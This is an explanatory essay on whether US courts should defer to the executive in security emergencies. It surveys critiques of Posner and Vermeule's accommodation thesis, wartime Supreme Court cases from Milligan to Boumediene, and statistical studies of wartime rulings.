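In *No Reason to Believe* (2008), David Cole, a law professor who has represented people in national security cases, challenges the burden of proof in Posner and Vermeule's book. Posner and Vermeule repeatedly answer their critics by saying that there is no reason to believe officials err more in emergencies, or that judges would do better. Cole objects that they apply this skepticism to judges but rarely to executives. They don't prove that officials choose well. The lawyer Mark Davies writes in a review that the book assumes officials are right on average, and that a decision to restrict liberty is no more likely to be wrong than one "to construct a highway".

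Cole thinks there is good reason to expect security officials to err on the side of security, because a president gets blamed for an attack but seldom for detaining the wrong foreigner. Holmes cites Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, who said that Vice President Cheney's legal adviser, David Addington, reasoned that because the president would be blamed for the next attack, he must have the power to do whatever he thought necessary to stop it. Judges face less of this pressure because they have life tenure.

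Posner already grants much of the point, since he admits that elections protect security better than liberty. But he can still say that judges don't know how far to correct for this bias toward security. A judge who suspects that officials detain too many people still has to decide which ones to release.

*Foolish Deference* (Huq 2007), a magazine review that Aziz Huq wrote while at the Brennan Center, bases its criticism on the government's record. Nearly three years after the 9/11 Commission reported, Congress had not finished acting on the Commission's proposals, so Huq did not believe the government had run out of ways to improve security without reducing liberty. The administration had also moved resources from the hunt for Osama bin Laden to the invasion of Iraq. An executive with plenty of experts may still ignore their advice.

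Posner and Vermeule would say that one bad administration proves little about the presidency. A more serious weakness is that courts could have fixed few of these failures, because no judge would have ordered the army to stay in Afghanistan. Huq is more persuasive about what judges can learn. He points to Canada's Supreme Court, which struck down a system of indefinite detention in 2007 and described how courts could gain experience in security matters or use expert advisers. The United States already had the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges hear requests for national security warrants. But Davies, who also favors review, doubts that this court has made the executive better at fighting terrorism.

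Huq also asks why judges should defer only on security. In 1943, Justice Jackson admitted in an opinion that judges knew little about education, but he still held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. If ignorance alone justified deference, judges would have to defer on schools too. Posner and Vermeule would probably reply that mistaken rulings on security, unlike those on schools, can get people killed.

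### Narrower jobs for judges

Some critics want judges to do less than a full review of the policy. Davies wants them to check that the agency has a reasonable explanation, as they do with ordinary regulations. This is stricter than Posner and Vermeule's rational-basis test, which would let the city keep its random subway searches. A judge reviewing an ordinary regulation would want the city's actual reasons, and would probably ask why it had passed over bomb-sniffing dogs that would prevent more deaths with fewer searches. She could send the policy back without claiming any expertise in bombs.

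The law professor Cass Sunstein takes a similar approach. Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance* summarizes him as arguing that courts should stop trying to weigh liberty against security themselves. Instead, they should require the legislature to approve measures that restrict liberty (a form of process-based review) and be skeptical of measures aimed at particular groups. The second rule addresses Waldron's worry because it applies when a majority is trading away other people's liberty.

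### Ackerman's emergency constitution

Ackerman, a Yale law professor, thought that judges could not be relied on to restrain the government after a terrorist attack and might do lasting damage by approving its actions. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed a statute that would give the president extra powers after a major attack but make them progressively harder to keep. The president could act alone for a week or two. After that, he would need votes in both houses of Congress, which would extend the powers for only two months at a time.

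| Vote | Share needed in each house | House members who could end the emergency | Senators who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 218 | 50 |
| Second | 60 percent | 175 | 41 |
| Third | 70 percent | 131 | 31 |
| Fourth and later | 80 percent | 88 | 21 |

About seven months after the attack, 21 senators could end the emergency, assuming that everyone votes and that a tie defeats the motion. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, a president can keep an emergency going unless two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto.

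During the emergency, the government could detain people on weaker evidence than the criminal law requires, but only for about 45 days, and it would compensate those it had held by mistake. Judges would make sure that the government treated detainees decently, released them on time and obeyed the voting rules, but they would not decide whether the emergency was justified. Nervous judges would find this easier than ruling on that question, because they could check votes and dates without assessing the threat of terrorism.

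Cole objected in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that it is wrong to lock up people without good evidence against them, even briefly and with compensation. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) to dividing the Constitution into one set of rules for normal times and another for emergencies. Terrorism has no clear beginning or end, and they feared that a separate regime would weaken the ordinary Constitution just when people most needed its guidance. They preferred that judges and officials keep arguing over hard cases under a single Constitution. Ackerman's reply, *This Is Not a War* (2004), warned that the real alternative was a president who claimed war powers for as long as terrorists existed.

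The accommodation side doubts that any such statute would bind a president. The War Powers Act, which Posner and Vermeule consider a dead letter, offers some support. It requires a president to end unauthorized hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases. In 2011, President Obama continued the air campaign in Libya past the limit by arguing that the campaign did not count as "hostilities". A president under Ackerman's statute might likewise dispute what counts as an "attack". Still, Ackerman's plan would require a recorded vote and give a detainee's lawyer a date to cite in court.

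### Black holes and grey holes

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has more faith in judges. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he distinguishes two ways a government can escape legal control. In a legal black hole, no law applies and no court can hear a complaint. In a grey hole, the victim gets a hearing, but the limits on the government are so weak that it can do nearly as it likes.

The utility that the Secretary of Energy has told to disconnect its inverters would be in a black hole if a statute barred all courts from hearing its case. It would be in a grey hole if a judge heard the case but accepted a one-page statement that the inverters were dangerous. A real example of a grey hole is *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), a British case about a man the government had detained without trial. The regulation allowed detention if the Home Secretary had "reasonable cause to believe" that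 a person had hostile associations. A majority of the House of Lords held that he only had to think he had reasonable cause.

Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse than black holes because they make lawless power look lawful. Jackson had a similar fear in *Korematsu*, but Dyzenhaus wants judges to do more than withhold their approval, by reading emergency statutes as requiring fair procedures and real reasons unless the legislature clearly rules these out.

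Vermeule replied in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009). The title refers to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt argued that law cannot limit a ruler in an emergency because "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated" (quoted in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, 2010). He concluded that the ruler must decide both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it.

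Vermeule finds both black holes and grey holes in the Administrative Procedure Act. The black holes exist because the Act does not cover military authority exercised in the field in wartime or, the Supreme Court has held, the president himself. The grey holes come from the Act's elastic terms. An agency may skip public comment for "good cause", and courts may strike down "arbitrary" decisions, but judges can relax both standards when they are afraid. Vermeule thinks this is unavoidable because legislators, who can't foresee the next crisis, write flexible terms, and judges will not want responsibility for stopping a measure that might have saved lives. He regards Dyzenhaus's hope of filling every hole as utopian.

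Vermeule may well be right that some holes will always exist, but a judge still has to decide what to do about the one in front of her. In his famous *Liversidge* dissent, Lord Atkin gave "reasonable cause" its ordinary meaning, so the majority did have a choice. The argument may also be narrower than it seems. *From Executive to Administration* (2008), a blog post about Vermeule's argument, notes that he limits it to national security emergencies, excluding economic emergencies and natural disasters, yet takes some examples from environmental regulation.

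### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Vermeule's claim that grey holes are unavoidable is a prediction about judges. It is wrong if judges regularly demand evidence and reject bad explanations while a threat continues. If they hear cases but accept whatever officials tell them, Dyzenhaus's remedy looks unrealistic, although his complaint would stand. Researchers can also check the record to see whether presidents obey limits written in statutes.

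It is harder to find out whether officials err in a consistent direction. Researchers would need to know how many detainees were dangerous and how many dangerous people the government missed, and officials often classify this information. The effect of judicial review on security is even harder to measure, because judges do not choose their cases at random and nobody sees the attacks that a policy prevented. Holmes and Posner could disagree for years about whether the same release order made anyone less safe.

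Other questions would remain even if everyone agreed on these facts. Evidence can show that a policy puts nearly all of its burden on noncitizens and saves ten lives a year, but not whether that is fair. Cole would oppose detaining some people without good evidence, whatever the benefit, while Posner and Vermeule would take the benefit into account. Dyzenhaus and Vermeule could agree that a hearing was a sham and still disagree about whether it was worse than no hearing.

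When nobody can tell whether an emergency measure works, a judge must still allow it or stop it. Where she places the burden of proof depends partly on how often such measures have turned out to be mistakes, and partly on whether she would rather risk an unnecessary detention or a preventable attack.

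## Do courts rule against the government only after the danger has passed?

Posner and Vermeule argue that judges defer during an emergency and grow bolder as it fades. If they are right, the government should win during a crisis and lose afterwards. The table lists nine Supreme Court rulings that both sides often cite. The delay runs from the date of the order or statute or, for men in military custody, from their arrest, capture or arrival in prison.

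| Case | Start | Ruling | Delay in months | State of the danger | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex parte Milligan* | Army arrests Milligan, October 5, 1864 | April 3, 1866 | 18 | Fighting over for about a year | Lost |
| *Schenck v. United States* | Espionage Act, June 15, 1917 | March 3, 1919 | 21 | Fighting over for almost four months | Won |
| *Hirabayashi v. United States* | Executive Order 9066, February 19, 1942 | June 21, 1943 | 16 | War continuing, invasion unlikely | Won |
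| *Korematsu v. United States* | Executive Order 9066 | December 18, 1944 | 34 | War continuing, West Coast safe | Won |
| *Ex parte Endo* | Executive Order 9066 | December 18, 1944 | 34 | War continuing, West Coast safe | Lost |
| *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* | Martial law in Hawaii, December 7, 1941 | February 25, 1946 | 51 | Fighting over for six months | Lost |
| *Rasul v. Bush* | First prisoners reach Guantánamo, January 11, 2002 | June 28, 2004 | 30 | War in Afghanistan continuing | Lost |
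| *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* | Hamdi's capture, late November 2001 | June 28, 2004 | 31 | War in Afghanistan continuing | Mostly lost |
| *Boumediene v. Bush* | Boumediene reaches Guantánamo, January 20, 2002 | June 12, 2008 | 77 | War in Afghanistan continuing | Lost |

Only two of the government's six defeats, *Milligan* and *Duncan*, came after the fighting had ended. The median delay was about 33 months for the defeats and 21 for the victories, but nine famous cases are too few to show that the Court takes longer to rule against the government. A war can also continue long after the threat that prompted a measure has passed, which matters a good deal for the 1944 cases.

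### The Civil War and the First World War

In April 1861, after a mob in Baltimore attacked Union troops on their way to Washington, President Lincoln suspended habeas corpus in Maryland. Soldiers then arrested John Merryman, a cavalryman they suspected of burning bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ. According to law professor Geoffrey Stone's *Civil Liberties in Wartime* (2003), guards turned a US marshal away from the fort where the army held Merryman, and Lincoln ignored the ruling. Taney had ruled against the government on the merits early in the war, but the army released Merryman only when it chose to, several weeks later.

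In *Ex parte Vallandigham* (1864), the full Supreme Court held that it had no power to review the military commission that had convicted a former congressman for an antiwar speech. The legal historian Harold Hyman, in *Milligan, Ex Parte 4 Wallace 2 (1866)*, describes the justices as avoiding a confrontation during the war and overcoming their restraint only in 1866.

The army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana opponent of the war, in October 1864, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring to help the Confederacy. President Andrew Johnson delayed the execution, which gave the U.S. Supreme Court time to hear the case, and reduced the sentence to life in prison. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no power to try Milligan. They announced the result a day after Johnson proclaimed the rebellion over in every state but Texas. In the Court's opinion, Justice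 David Davis acknowledged that "the temper of the times" had prevented calm deliberation during the war, and that the justices could now decide without passion because "the public safety is assured".

*Ex parte Milligan* is some of the best evidence for the accommodation thesis. The ruling did the government little harm because, as a teaching edition of the case notes, few people in 1866 still wanted to punish Northerners who had opposed the war. Milligan went home after 18 months in custody. He later sued the officers responsible, and a jury awarded him five dollars.

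The First World War speech cases fit the thesis badly because the government kept winning them through 1920, after the fighting had stopped. The Justice Department prosecuted more than 2,000 people for disloyal speech, and one minister got 15 years for distributing a pacifist pamphlet. The Supreme Court did not decide any of the main Espionage Act speech cases until March 1919, almost four months after the Armistice. In *Schenck v. United States* it unanimously upheld the conviction of a Socialist Party official who had mailed leaflets against the draft. A week later it upheld the ten-year sentence of Eugene Debs, who had won almost a million votes for president in 1912.

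The justices still deferred after the danger from Germany had passed. A defender of the thesis could plausibly answer that a new fear had replaced it, since bombings, strikes and the Russian Revolution set off the Red Scare of 1919 and 1920. But if any public fear can extend the emergency, hardly any ruling could count against the thesis.

Some trial judges, unlike the justices, ruled against the government during the First World War itself. Learned Hand in New York, George Bourquin in Montana and Charles Amidon in North Dakota all read the Espionage Act narrowly. An appeals court reversed Hand within months, and Congress, angered by the three judges, passed the much broader Sedition Act in 1918. According to Stone, the Supreme Court overruled every one of its First World War speech decisions over the next half-century. That was too late to help the people imprisoned under the two acts, all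 of whom the government had released by 1923.

### The Japanese American cases

About ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone from areas it chose. On the West Coast, the army imposed a curfew on people of Japanese descent, then ordered them to leave. It sent about 120,000 of them, two-thirds of whom were American citizens, to camps.

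Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, broke the curfew and refused to report for removal. Because his two sentences ran at the same time, the justices reviewed only the curfew conviction, and they upheld it unanimously in June 1943. The US Navy had won the Battle of Midway a year earlier, although Japanese troops still held an Alaskan island. The ruling had little immediate effect, since the army had already removed the people the curfew covered. But it made the next case, *Korematsu*, harder for the justices. According to HistoryNet, when they discussed it in private, Justice Wiley Rutledge said he had known that if he went along with the curfew he would have to go along with detention.

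The Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction by 6 to 3 on December 18, 1944, when a Japanese landing in California was no longer a serious possibility. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, judged the army's order by the danger of 1942 and refused to use "the calm perspective of hindsight". Secretary of War Henry Stimson had recommended ending the exclusion in May 1944, according to the National Archives' *Ending the Exclusion*, a chapter of a federal commission's report. Roosevelt acted on the advice only after the November election.

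Mitsuye Endo won her case the same day. She was a 24-year-old citizen whose loyalty the government did not dispute, and her lawyer had filed a habeas petition for her in 1942. Officials offered to release her if she stayed away from the West Coast. She refused because accepting would have ended the case, and she remained in a camp in Utah. In *Ex parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency running the camps had no authority to detain a citizen it admitted was loyal.

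In *When the Court (Almost) Closed the Camps* (2022), the law professor Stephen Vladeck argues that the justices understood this ruling would close the camps. The opinion was ready before Thanksgiving, and its author, Justice William Douglas, sent Chief Justice Harlan Stone angry memos about the delay. On Sunday, December 17, the government announced that it would lift the exclusion from January 2, and the Court released both decisions the next day. Vladeck relies on research by Patrick Gudridge, who found ample evidence that someone had tipped off the White House, probably Stone, Justice Felix Frankfurter or both.

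It is therefore uncertain how much credit the ruling deserves. *Continuing Significance of Ex parte Endo* (2023), a law journal article, credits Endo's petition with forcing the administration to face the program's dubious legal basis. But Stimson had wanted to end the exclusion since May for his own reasons. The administration announced the end of the exclusion on a Sunday, a day before the ruling, which suggests that it wanted to appear to be acting voluntarily. The last camp closed in March 1946.

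Geoffrey Stone lists several wartime defeats for the government that get less attention. On the day it decided *Hirabayashi*, the Court made it much harder to strip a naturalized Communist of his citizenship. In June 1944, six days after the Allied landings in Normandy, it reversed the conviction of a man who had distributed pamphlets attacking the war, the president and Jews. The same day, it stopped the government from canceling a naturalized German's citizenship because of "sinister-sounding" remarks. Stone says these rulings did much to end the prosecution of antiwar speech and stopped the campaign to denaturalize former members of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi group. But none of them concerned a measure that commanders had called a military necessity, and the Soviet Union was an ally when the Court protected the Communist.

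Hawaii is a better test because a judge there did confront the commanders. After Pearl Harbor, the army took over criminal trials and used officers as judges, most of whom had no legal training. Densho Encyclopedia's *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* counts 22,480 trials in Honolulu's provost courts in 1942 and 1943, 99 percent of which ended in conviction. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, military orders of August 1943 barred judges from even accepting a habeas petition, and a military tribunal could punish a violation with death.

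In March 1944, a civilian shipfitter named Lloyd Duncan, jailed by a provost court for fighting with two Marine sentries, asked federal judge Delbert Metzger to free him. Admiral Chester Nimitz and General Robert Richardson testified that Hawaii was still in danger, but under questioning both admitted that a sizable invasion was very improbable. Metzger ruled for Duncan in April. Posner and Vermeule think judges cannot do this kind of review well, but Metzger seems to have done it competently in a few weeks.

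An appeals court reversed the trial judge in November 1944, a week after martial law had ended. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case, *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*, in February 1945 and heard argument on the fourth anniversary of Pearl Harbor. In February 1946 it ruled for Duncan by 6 to 2, holding that Congress had not authorized the military trials. By then most of the prisoners were free. Stone cites *Duncan* as a ruling made less than a year after Pearl Harbor, but it came more than four years after the attack.

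### Seventy-four years to disown *Korematsu*

In 1983, Fred Korematsu asked a federal court in San Francisco to set aside his conviction. Judge Marilyn Patel did so, finding that the government had knowingly withheld information that contradicted General John DeWitt's report, which it had asked the courts to rely on. DeWitt had claimed there was no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal, although the FBI had told the Attorney General that the demand for mass removal was based on public hysteria rather than fact. Other courts cleared Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui, whose curfew cases the Supreme Court had decided together. As a trial judge, Patel could correct the facts but could not overrule the Supreme Court, so its legal holding survived.

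Congress then provided redress that the courts could not. In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, it attributed the internment to "racial prejudice, wartime hysteria, and a failure of political leadership", apologized, and provided $20,000 for each surviving internee. In 2011, the acting Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, admitted that his office had misled the justices.

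The Supreme Court itself did not repudiate *Korematsu* until *Trump v. Hawaii* in June 2018. President Trump had barred many nationals of several countries, most of them mainly Muslim, from entering the United States. The challengers argued that he had acted out of hostility to Muslims, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent compared the case to *Korematsu*. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the comparison, but he called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and said that history had already overruled it. His majority opinion upheld the ban, 5 to 4, under a lenient test that required only a plausible connection to national security. Vladeck says only that the majority "purported to overrule" *Korematsu*. Strictly speaking, the justices did not need to decide anything about that case to rule on the ban.

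When the Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* in 2018, 74 years after deciding it, most of the internees had died. The Court also risked little, because no president was then asking to detain citizens by race. Posner and Vermeule could count this as another case of judges opposing the government only after the danger had passed. Still, *Korematsu* had lost its authority long before 2018. Geoffrey Stone noted in 2003 that the Court had never cited it with approval of its result, and any government lawyer who relied on it would have embarrassed his client.

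It is harder to say which part of *Korematsu* the justices rejected. Roberts condemned the forced relocation of citizens because of their race. But the 1944 majority had also accepted the military's account of the facts without checking it, and might not have upheld the order otherwise. Sotomayor thought the 2018 majority was making the same mistake by giving so much weight to the president's stated reasons. Roberts's supporters can fairly answer that judges had deferred to presidents on the admission of foreigners for more than a century. On either view, a president who gives a plausible security reason and avoids explicit racial categories still has room to act.

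Geoffrey Stone argues that even in wartime presidents have not restricted civil liberties in defiance of settled Supreme Court decisions, so a late ruling can protect people in the next war. The choice of Guantánamo suggests a limit to this protection, because officials took precedent seriously but held prisoners where they thought no court could reach them. In December 2001, Justice Department lawyers advised that federal courts probably could not hear cases from the base, relying on a 1950 decision that had denied habeas corpus to German prisoners held abroad.

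### Rulings during the war on terror

On June 28, 2004, the Court held in *Rasul v. Bush* that federal judges could hear habeas petitions from Guantánamo. The same day it ruled on Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan whom the military was holding without charge in a naval brig. The government's evidence was a short statement by a Defense Department official who had no firsthand knowledge of the capture. Eight of the nine justices rejected the government's claim that this was enough evidence, though they disagreed about why. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's lead opinion held that Congress had authorized the detention of enemy fighters, but that a citizen must be able to learn the factual grounds for his detention and contest them before a neutral decision maker.

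Critics of deference read these cases, and *Boumediene* four years later, as rulings made during an emergency. American troops were fighting in Afghanistan both times. Bombs on trains in Madrid had killed about 190 people less than four months before *Hamdi*, and more American soldiers died in Afghanistan in 2008 than in any earlier year of the war. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Boumediene* with three colleagues, wrote that the ruling "will almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed". Posner and Vermeule had suggested that the emergency might already have run its course by 2006, but the four dissenters evidently thought it was continuing in 2008.

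The accommodation side has a better reply: the government received considerable deference even though it lost. O'Connor would have allowed hearsay evidence and a presumption in the government's favor, and she suggested that a military tribunal might suffice. Hamdi never got his hearing. In October 2004, the government flew him to Saudi Arabia on condition that he give up his American citizenship.

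At Guantánamo, the Defense Department responded to *Rasul* within days by setting up its own tribunals, which reviewed 558 prisoners and cleared 38. The ruling's most important immediate effect was probably that lawyers gained access to the prisoners. Shafiq Rasul was already home in Britain. Congress took away the courts' power to hear the prisoners' petitions in 2005, and did so again in 2006 after the Court ruled for another prisoner in *Hamdan*. In *Boumediene*, the Court struck down the 2006 provision by 5 to 4, holding that Congress had in effect suspended habeas corpus without meeting the Constitution's conditions. By then, some prisoners had waited more than six years for a judge to examine their cases.

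The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the military could hold José Padilla, an American citizen. Federal agents arrested him at a Chicago airport in 2002, and the president then handed him to the military. In 2004, the Court dismissed his petition because his lawyer had filed it in the wrong district. When a new petition was about to reach the justices, the government charged him with ordinary crimes and moved him to a civilian jail, and the Court declined to hear the case. As with Endo, officials gave way when a ruling was near, and no one can be sure how the Court would have ruled on Padilla's detention.

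### Who got out after *Boumediene*?

About 270 men remained at Guantánamo when the Court decided *Boumediene*. More than 500 had already left, nearly all because the executive chose to send them home or to another country. The ruling gave the remaining men a hearing before a federal trial judge in Washington.

At first the hearings made a difference. In November 2008, Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, ordered the release of Lakhdar Boumediene and four of the five men seized with him in Bosnia, because the main charge against them rested on a single unnamed source. Boumediene went to France the following May. Researchers at Seton Hall University's law school found that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 habeas cases after the ruling, but only one of the next 12.

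Between those two groups of cases, the D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from the Washington trial judges, made it easier for the government to win. In 2010 it held that the government need only show that a prisoner was more likely than not part of al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and that it could use hearsay to do so. Later that year, in *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, the court reversed a prisoner's victory and told trial judges to consider suspicious facts together, since several weak clues may add up to strong evidence. This reasoning about probability is sound, but it made it harder for prisoners to win by discrediting the evidence one item at a time.

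The only detainee in the later group to win, a Yemeni named Adnan Latif, lost on appeal in 2011. The D.C. Circuit ruled that judges should presume that a government intelligence report accurately records what its source said, although officers had written this one in chaotic conditions near the Afghan border. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, thought the majority came close to holding that "whatever the government says must be treated as true". The Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2012, and Latif died at Guantánamo three months later.

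Even prisoners who won could remain in custody. In October 2008, a trial judge ordered the government to release 17 Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority from western China, into the United States. The government no longer claimed they were enemy fighters, but could not safely send them back to China. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order in 2009, holding that judges could not make the government admit foreigners. The last three remained in custody until Slovakia accepted them at the end of 2013.

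Some scholars blame the D.C. Circuit for depriving *Boumediene* of practical effect. The court's defenders can say that by 2010 the executive had released the men with the strongest claims, so judges were bound to rule for the government more often. Both explanations may be true, and the win rate alone can't show how much each contributed. The *Latif* ruling is stronger evidence for the critics because it made it harder for later prisoners to win on the same facts.

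### Why do the rulings come late?

Ordinary delay explains much of why these rulings come late. Endo's trial judge heard her petition in July 1942 and took almost a year to deny it without giving reasons. Korematsu's case first went to the Supreme Court in 1943, to settle only whether he could appeal a sentence of probation. Nobody asked a court to free Milligan until after Lee's surrender, so the justices could not have ruled in his favor during the fighting. Officials can count on such delays. Roosevelt's Attorney General, Francis Biddle, later guessed that the president had thought the Supreme Court would have to decide whether internment was legal, and that "probably a long meanwhile" would pass first.

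But the Court can rule quickly when it wants to. It decided *Ex parte Quirin*, the case of eight Nazi saboteurs, about three weeks after their military trial began in July 1942. In 1952, during the Korean War, it stopped the government's seizure of the steel mills in under two months. If the justices had treated the detention of 120,000 people as equally urgent, they could have settled it long before 1944.

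There is some evidence that the justices waited on purpose. Chief Justice Stone held back *Endo* for several weeks, possibly to let the administration move first. In April 2007, the Court declined to hear *Boumediene*, partly because two justices wanted the prisoners to try other remedies first, and then changed its mind in June. These delays add up to only a few months, but narrow rulings can cause longer ones. By ruling only on the curfew in *Hirabayashi* in 1943, the justices put off the question of removal for another 18 months, while most of the people it concerned were held in camps.

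The remaining explanation is that judges became less afraid. Justice Davis said nearly as much in *Milligan*. Justice Douglas, who later called his vote with the *Korematsu* majority a mistake, wrote that public opinion often makes the Court "cautious when it should be bold". But reduced fear cannot explain why Korematsu lost and Endo won on the same day. The difference was that in Korematsu's case the government had to defend the claim that the army could have believed there was a danger in 1942, whereas in Endo's it had to justify still holding someone officials knew to be loyal.

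Judges also learn how officials have used their powers. On April 28, 2004, the justices heard argument in *Hamdi* and *Padilla*, and one asked what would stop the government from torturing a prisoner if courts could not review his detention. The government's lawyer answered that the executive did not do such things. That evening CBS broadcast the photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Nobody outside the Court can say whether the photographs changed a vote, but they gave the justices a reason, unrelated to the likelihood of another attack, to doubt the government's assurances.

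## What do statistical studies of Supreme Court decisions show?

Both sides choose their own examples. Chief Justice Rehnquist compared *Quirin* and the Japanese American cases with *Milligan* and *Duncan*, and concluded that the Court protects civil liberties more once the fighting stops. People who disagree often cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel seizure case, but Rehnquist's side can reply that the Korean War was not much of a crisis. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) complained that writers who never define a crisis can count whichever cases suit them. They counted all the rights cases over six decades to test the crisis thesis, which in their version holds that the justices allow more restrictions on rights in wartime than they would in peacetime.

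### Sixty years of rights cases

Epstein and colleagues studied 3,344 cases that the Court heard between October 1941 and April 2002. Each involved a claimed violation of rights, such as an illegal search, race discrimination or censorship. They counted a case as wartime if the justices heard argument during the Second World War, the Korean, Vietnam or Gulf wars, or the first five months of the war in Afghanistan. They used the date of argument because the justices usually vote within a few days of it and seldom change the outcome later. About 23 percent of the cases fell in wartime.

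Comparing win rates in wartime and peacetime would be misleading, because the justices who sat in wartime happened to be more liberal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a liberal Court sides with people claiming rights in 60 percent of peacetime cases, a conservative Court does so in 40 percent, and war lowers claimants' win rate by ten percentage points. If the liberal Court hears every wartime case, claimants win 50 percent of them. If it hears 300 of 1,000 peacetime cases and the conservative Court hears the other 700, claimants win 46 percent, so war would appear to have helped claimants when it had hurt them.

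To avoid this, they paired each wartime case with a peacetime case that was similar in year, how liberal the middle justice was, which way the lower court had ruled, and whether the decision made the front page of the *New York Times*. They judged each justice's politics by newspaper editorials written before confirmation, since later votes might reflect the war. Exact matches are rare, so software picked the closest one. Before matching, the average wartime case dated from 1964 and the average peacetime case from 1977. After matching, both averages were 1967.

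*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a summary by Epstein, Ho and colleagues of their own article, reports that war made rights claimants about ten percentage points less likely to win cases unrelated to the war. Claimants won about 49 percent of rights cases from 1953 on, so a ten-point drop would mean losing roughly one in five of the cases they would otherwise have won. The effect appeared in free speech, race discrimination and sex discrimination cases. It was consistent across the four terms of the Second World War but small during Vietnam, and there were too few cases during the Gulf War to say much.

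The Court's lower support in wartime for rights claims unrelated to the war is hard to reconcile with Posner and Vermeule's argument for deference, which is that officials know more than judges about threats. That knowledge gives judges no reason to rule against someone who sues over sex discrimination. The result fits better with the panic theory, or with the idea that justices rally around the flag like other people. It also isn't strictly a finding about presidents, because some of these claimants may have lost to a state or a city.

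### Cases about the war itself

Almost everyone who believed the crisis thesis expected the effect to be strongest in cases that arose from a war. Epstein and colleagues counted a case as war-related if the dispute began during a war and the war caused it. This group included draft cases, prosecutions of war protesters, cases about the removal of Japanese Americans and suits over wartime price controls. The researchers classified cases by their facts, not by whether the opinion mentioned the war, because justices might mention it mainly when they had decided to rule against the claimant.

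Only 134 cases qualified. The justices heard 62 of them during the war and 72 after it ended. (*Duncan*, heard in December 1945, would be in the later group.) Claimants did about equally well in both groups, so Epstein and colleagues found no sign that the Court was more deferential during the fighting than afterwards.

That is weak evidence of no effect. A gap of ten percentage points would amount to about six of the 62 cases. With groups this small and win rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way. If war lowered these claimants' win rate by the same ten points as everyone else's, a simple comparison would detect the drop only about one time in five. To have a good chance of detecting it, researchers would need nearly 800 war cases, about six times as many as the Court decided in those 60 years.

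Even a precise estimate of zero difference would have limited meaning, because every case in the comparison arose from a war. The justices could defer heavily to the military both during the war and for years after it, and the two groups of cases would look the same. The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that judges become bolder once the danger fades, and it can't show whether judges examine war measures closely. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the justices decide war cases by asking whether Congress approved the measure, a question that has little to do with how liberal the justices are.

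Epstein and colleagues advise judges to give less weight to precedents set in ordinary cases during wartime. A 1943 ruling on police searches, for example, remains a precedent in peacetime, although the justices might have decided the case differently a few years later. Justice Jackson worried about the principles that courts lay down when they approve military orders, but on this evidence the more common danger may lie in routine cases that nobody connects with the war.

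### Cases that matter to a president

In *Wartime Judgments of Presidential Power* (2009), the political scientist William Howell examined three famous cases that presidents lost, *Milligan*, *Youngstown* and *Boumediene*. He reasoned that if justices made allowances for war even in these cases, they surely did so in cases the president won. He found such allowances in all three. In *Boumediene*, for example, the majority said the law must give the executive "substantial authority to apprehend and detain those who pose a real danger". Howell cautioned that this does not prove that war changes votes, because justices may decide on other grounds and then write something reassuring for the public.

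*Voting For The President* (Howell and Ahmed 2012) examined about 2,200 Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the United States, a cabinet member or the president was a named party. The government won 63 percent of them in wartime and 65 percent in peacetime, so the raw figures show no sign of wartime deference.

A president has little interest in most of these cases, many of which are criminal appeals and tax disputes. To find the ones he cares about, Howell and Ahmed picked those that the Solicitor General argued in person, about one in eight. The *New York Times* covered 15 percent of these around the time of argument, compared with 4 percent of the rest. The Solicitor General's personal involvement is a reasonable sign that a case is important, though he may also argue one because the legal question interests him.

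They next compared each justice's wartime and peacetime votes, mostly under the same president. In cases that the Solicitor General argued, justices were seven or eight percentage points more likely to vote for the government during a war. That difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven or eight. In the other cases, war made no difference.

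The result is stronger for cases about the meaning of a statute. There the justices were 14 or 15 points more likely to side with the government, nearly matching the 16-point advantage the government has when it brings the case to the Court. Other estimation methods gave figures of 11 to 23 points, and the pattern did not depend on the Second World War. In constitutional cases Howell and Ahmed found no effect, but their margin of error was about 18 points either way, so this result is about as inconclusive as the one for war cases in the earlier study.

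(Howell and Ahmed describe Epstein and colleagues as finding the larger effect in cases about the war, which is the reverse of what they found. The two studies don't actually conflict, because many of the Solicitor General's cases had nothing to do with a war.)

It is less clear that the 15 points measure deference. Congress tends to pass broad statutes in wartime, so the government might win more statutory cases even if judges were no more lenient than usual. Justices can also often choose whether to decide a case on a statute or on the Constitution, and Howell and Ahmed sorted the cases by reading the opinions. They acknowledge that justices who want to rule against a wartime president may prefer constitutional grounds, which would raise the government's win rate in statutory cases and lower it in constitutional ones.

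### How long does the effect last?

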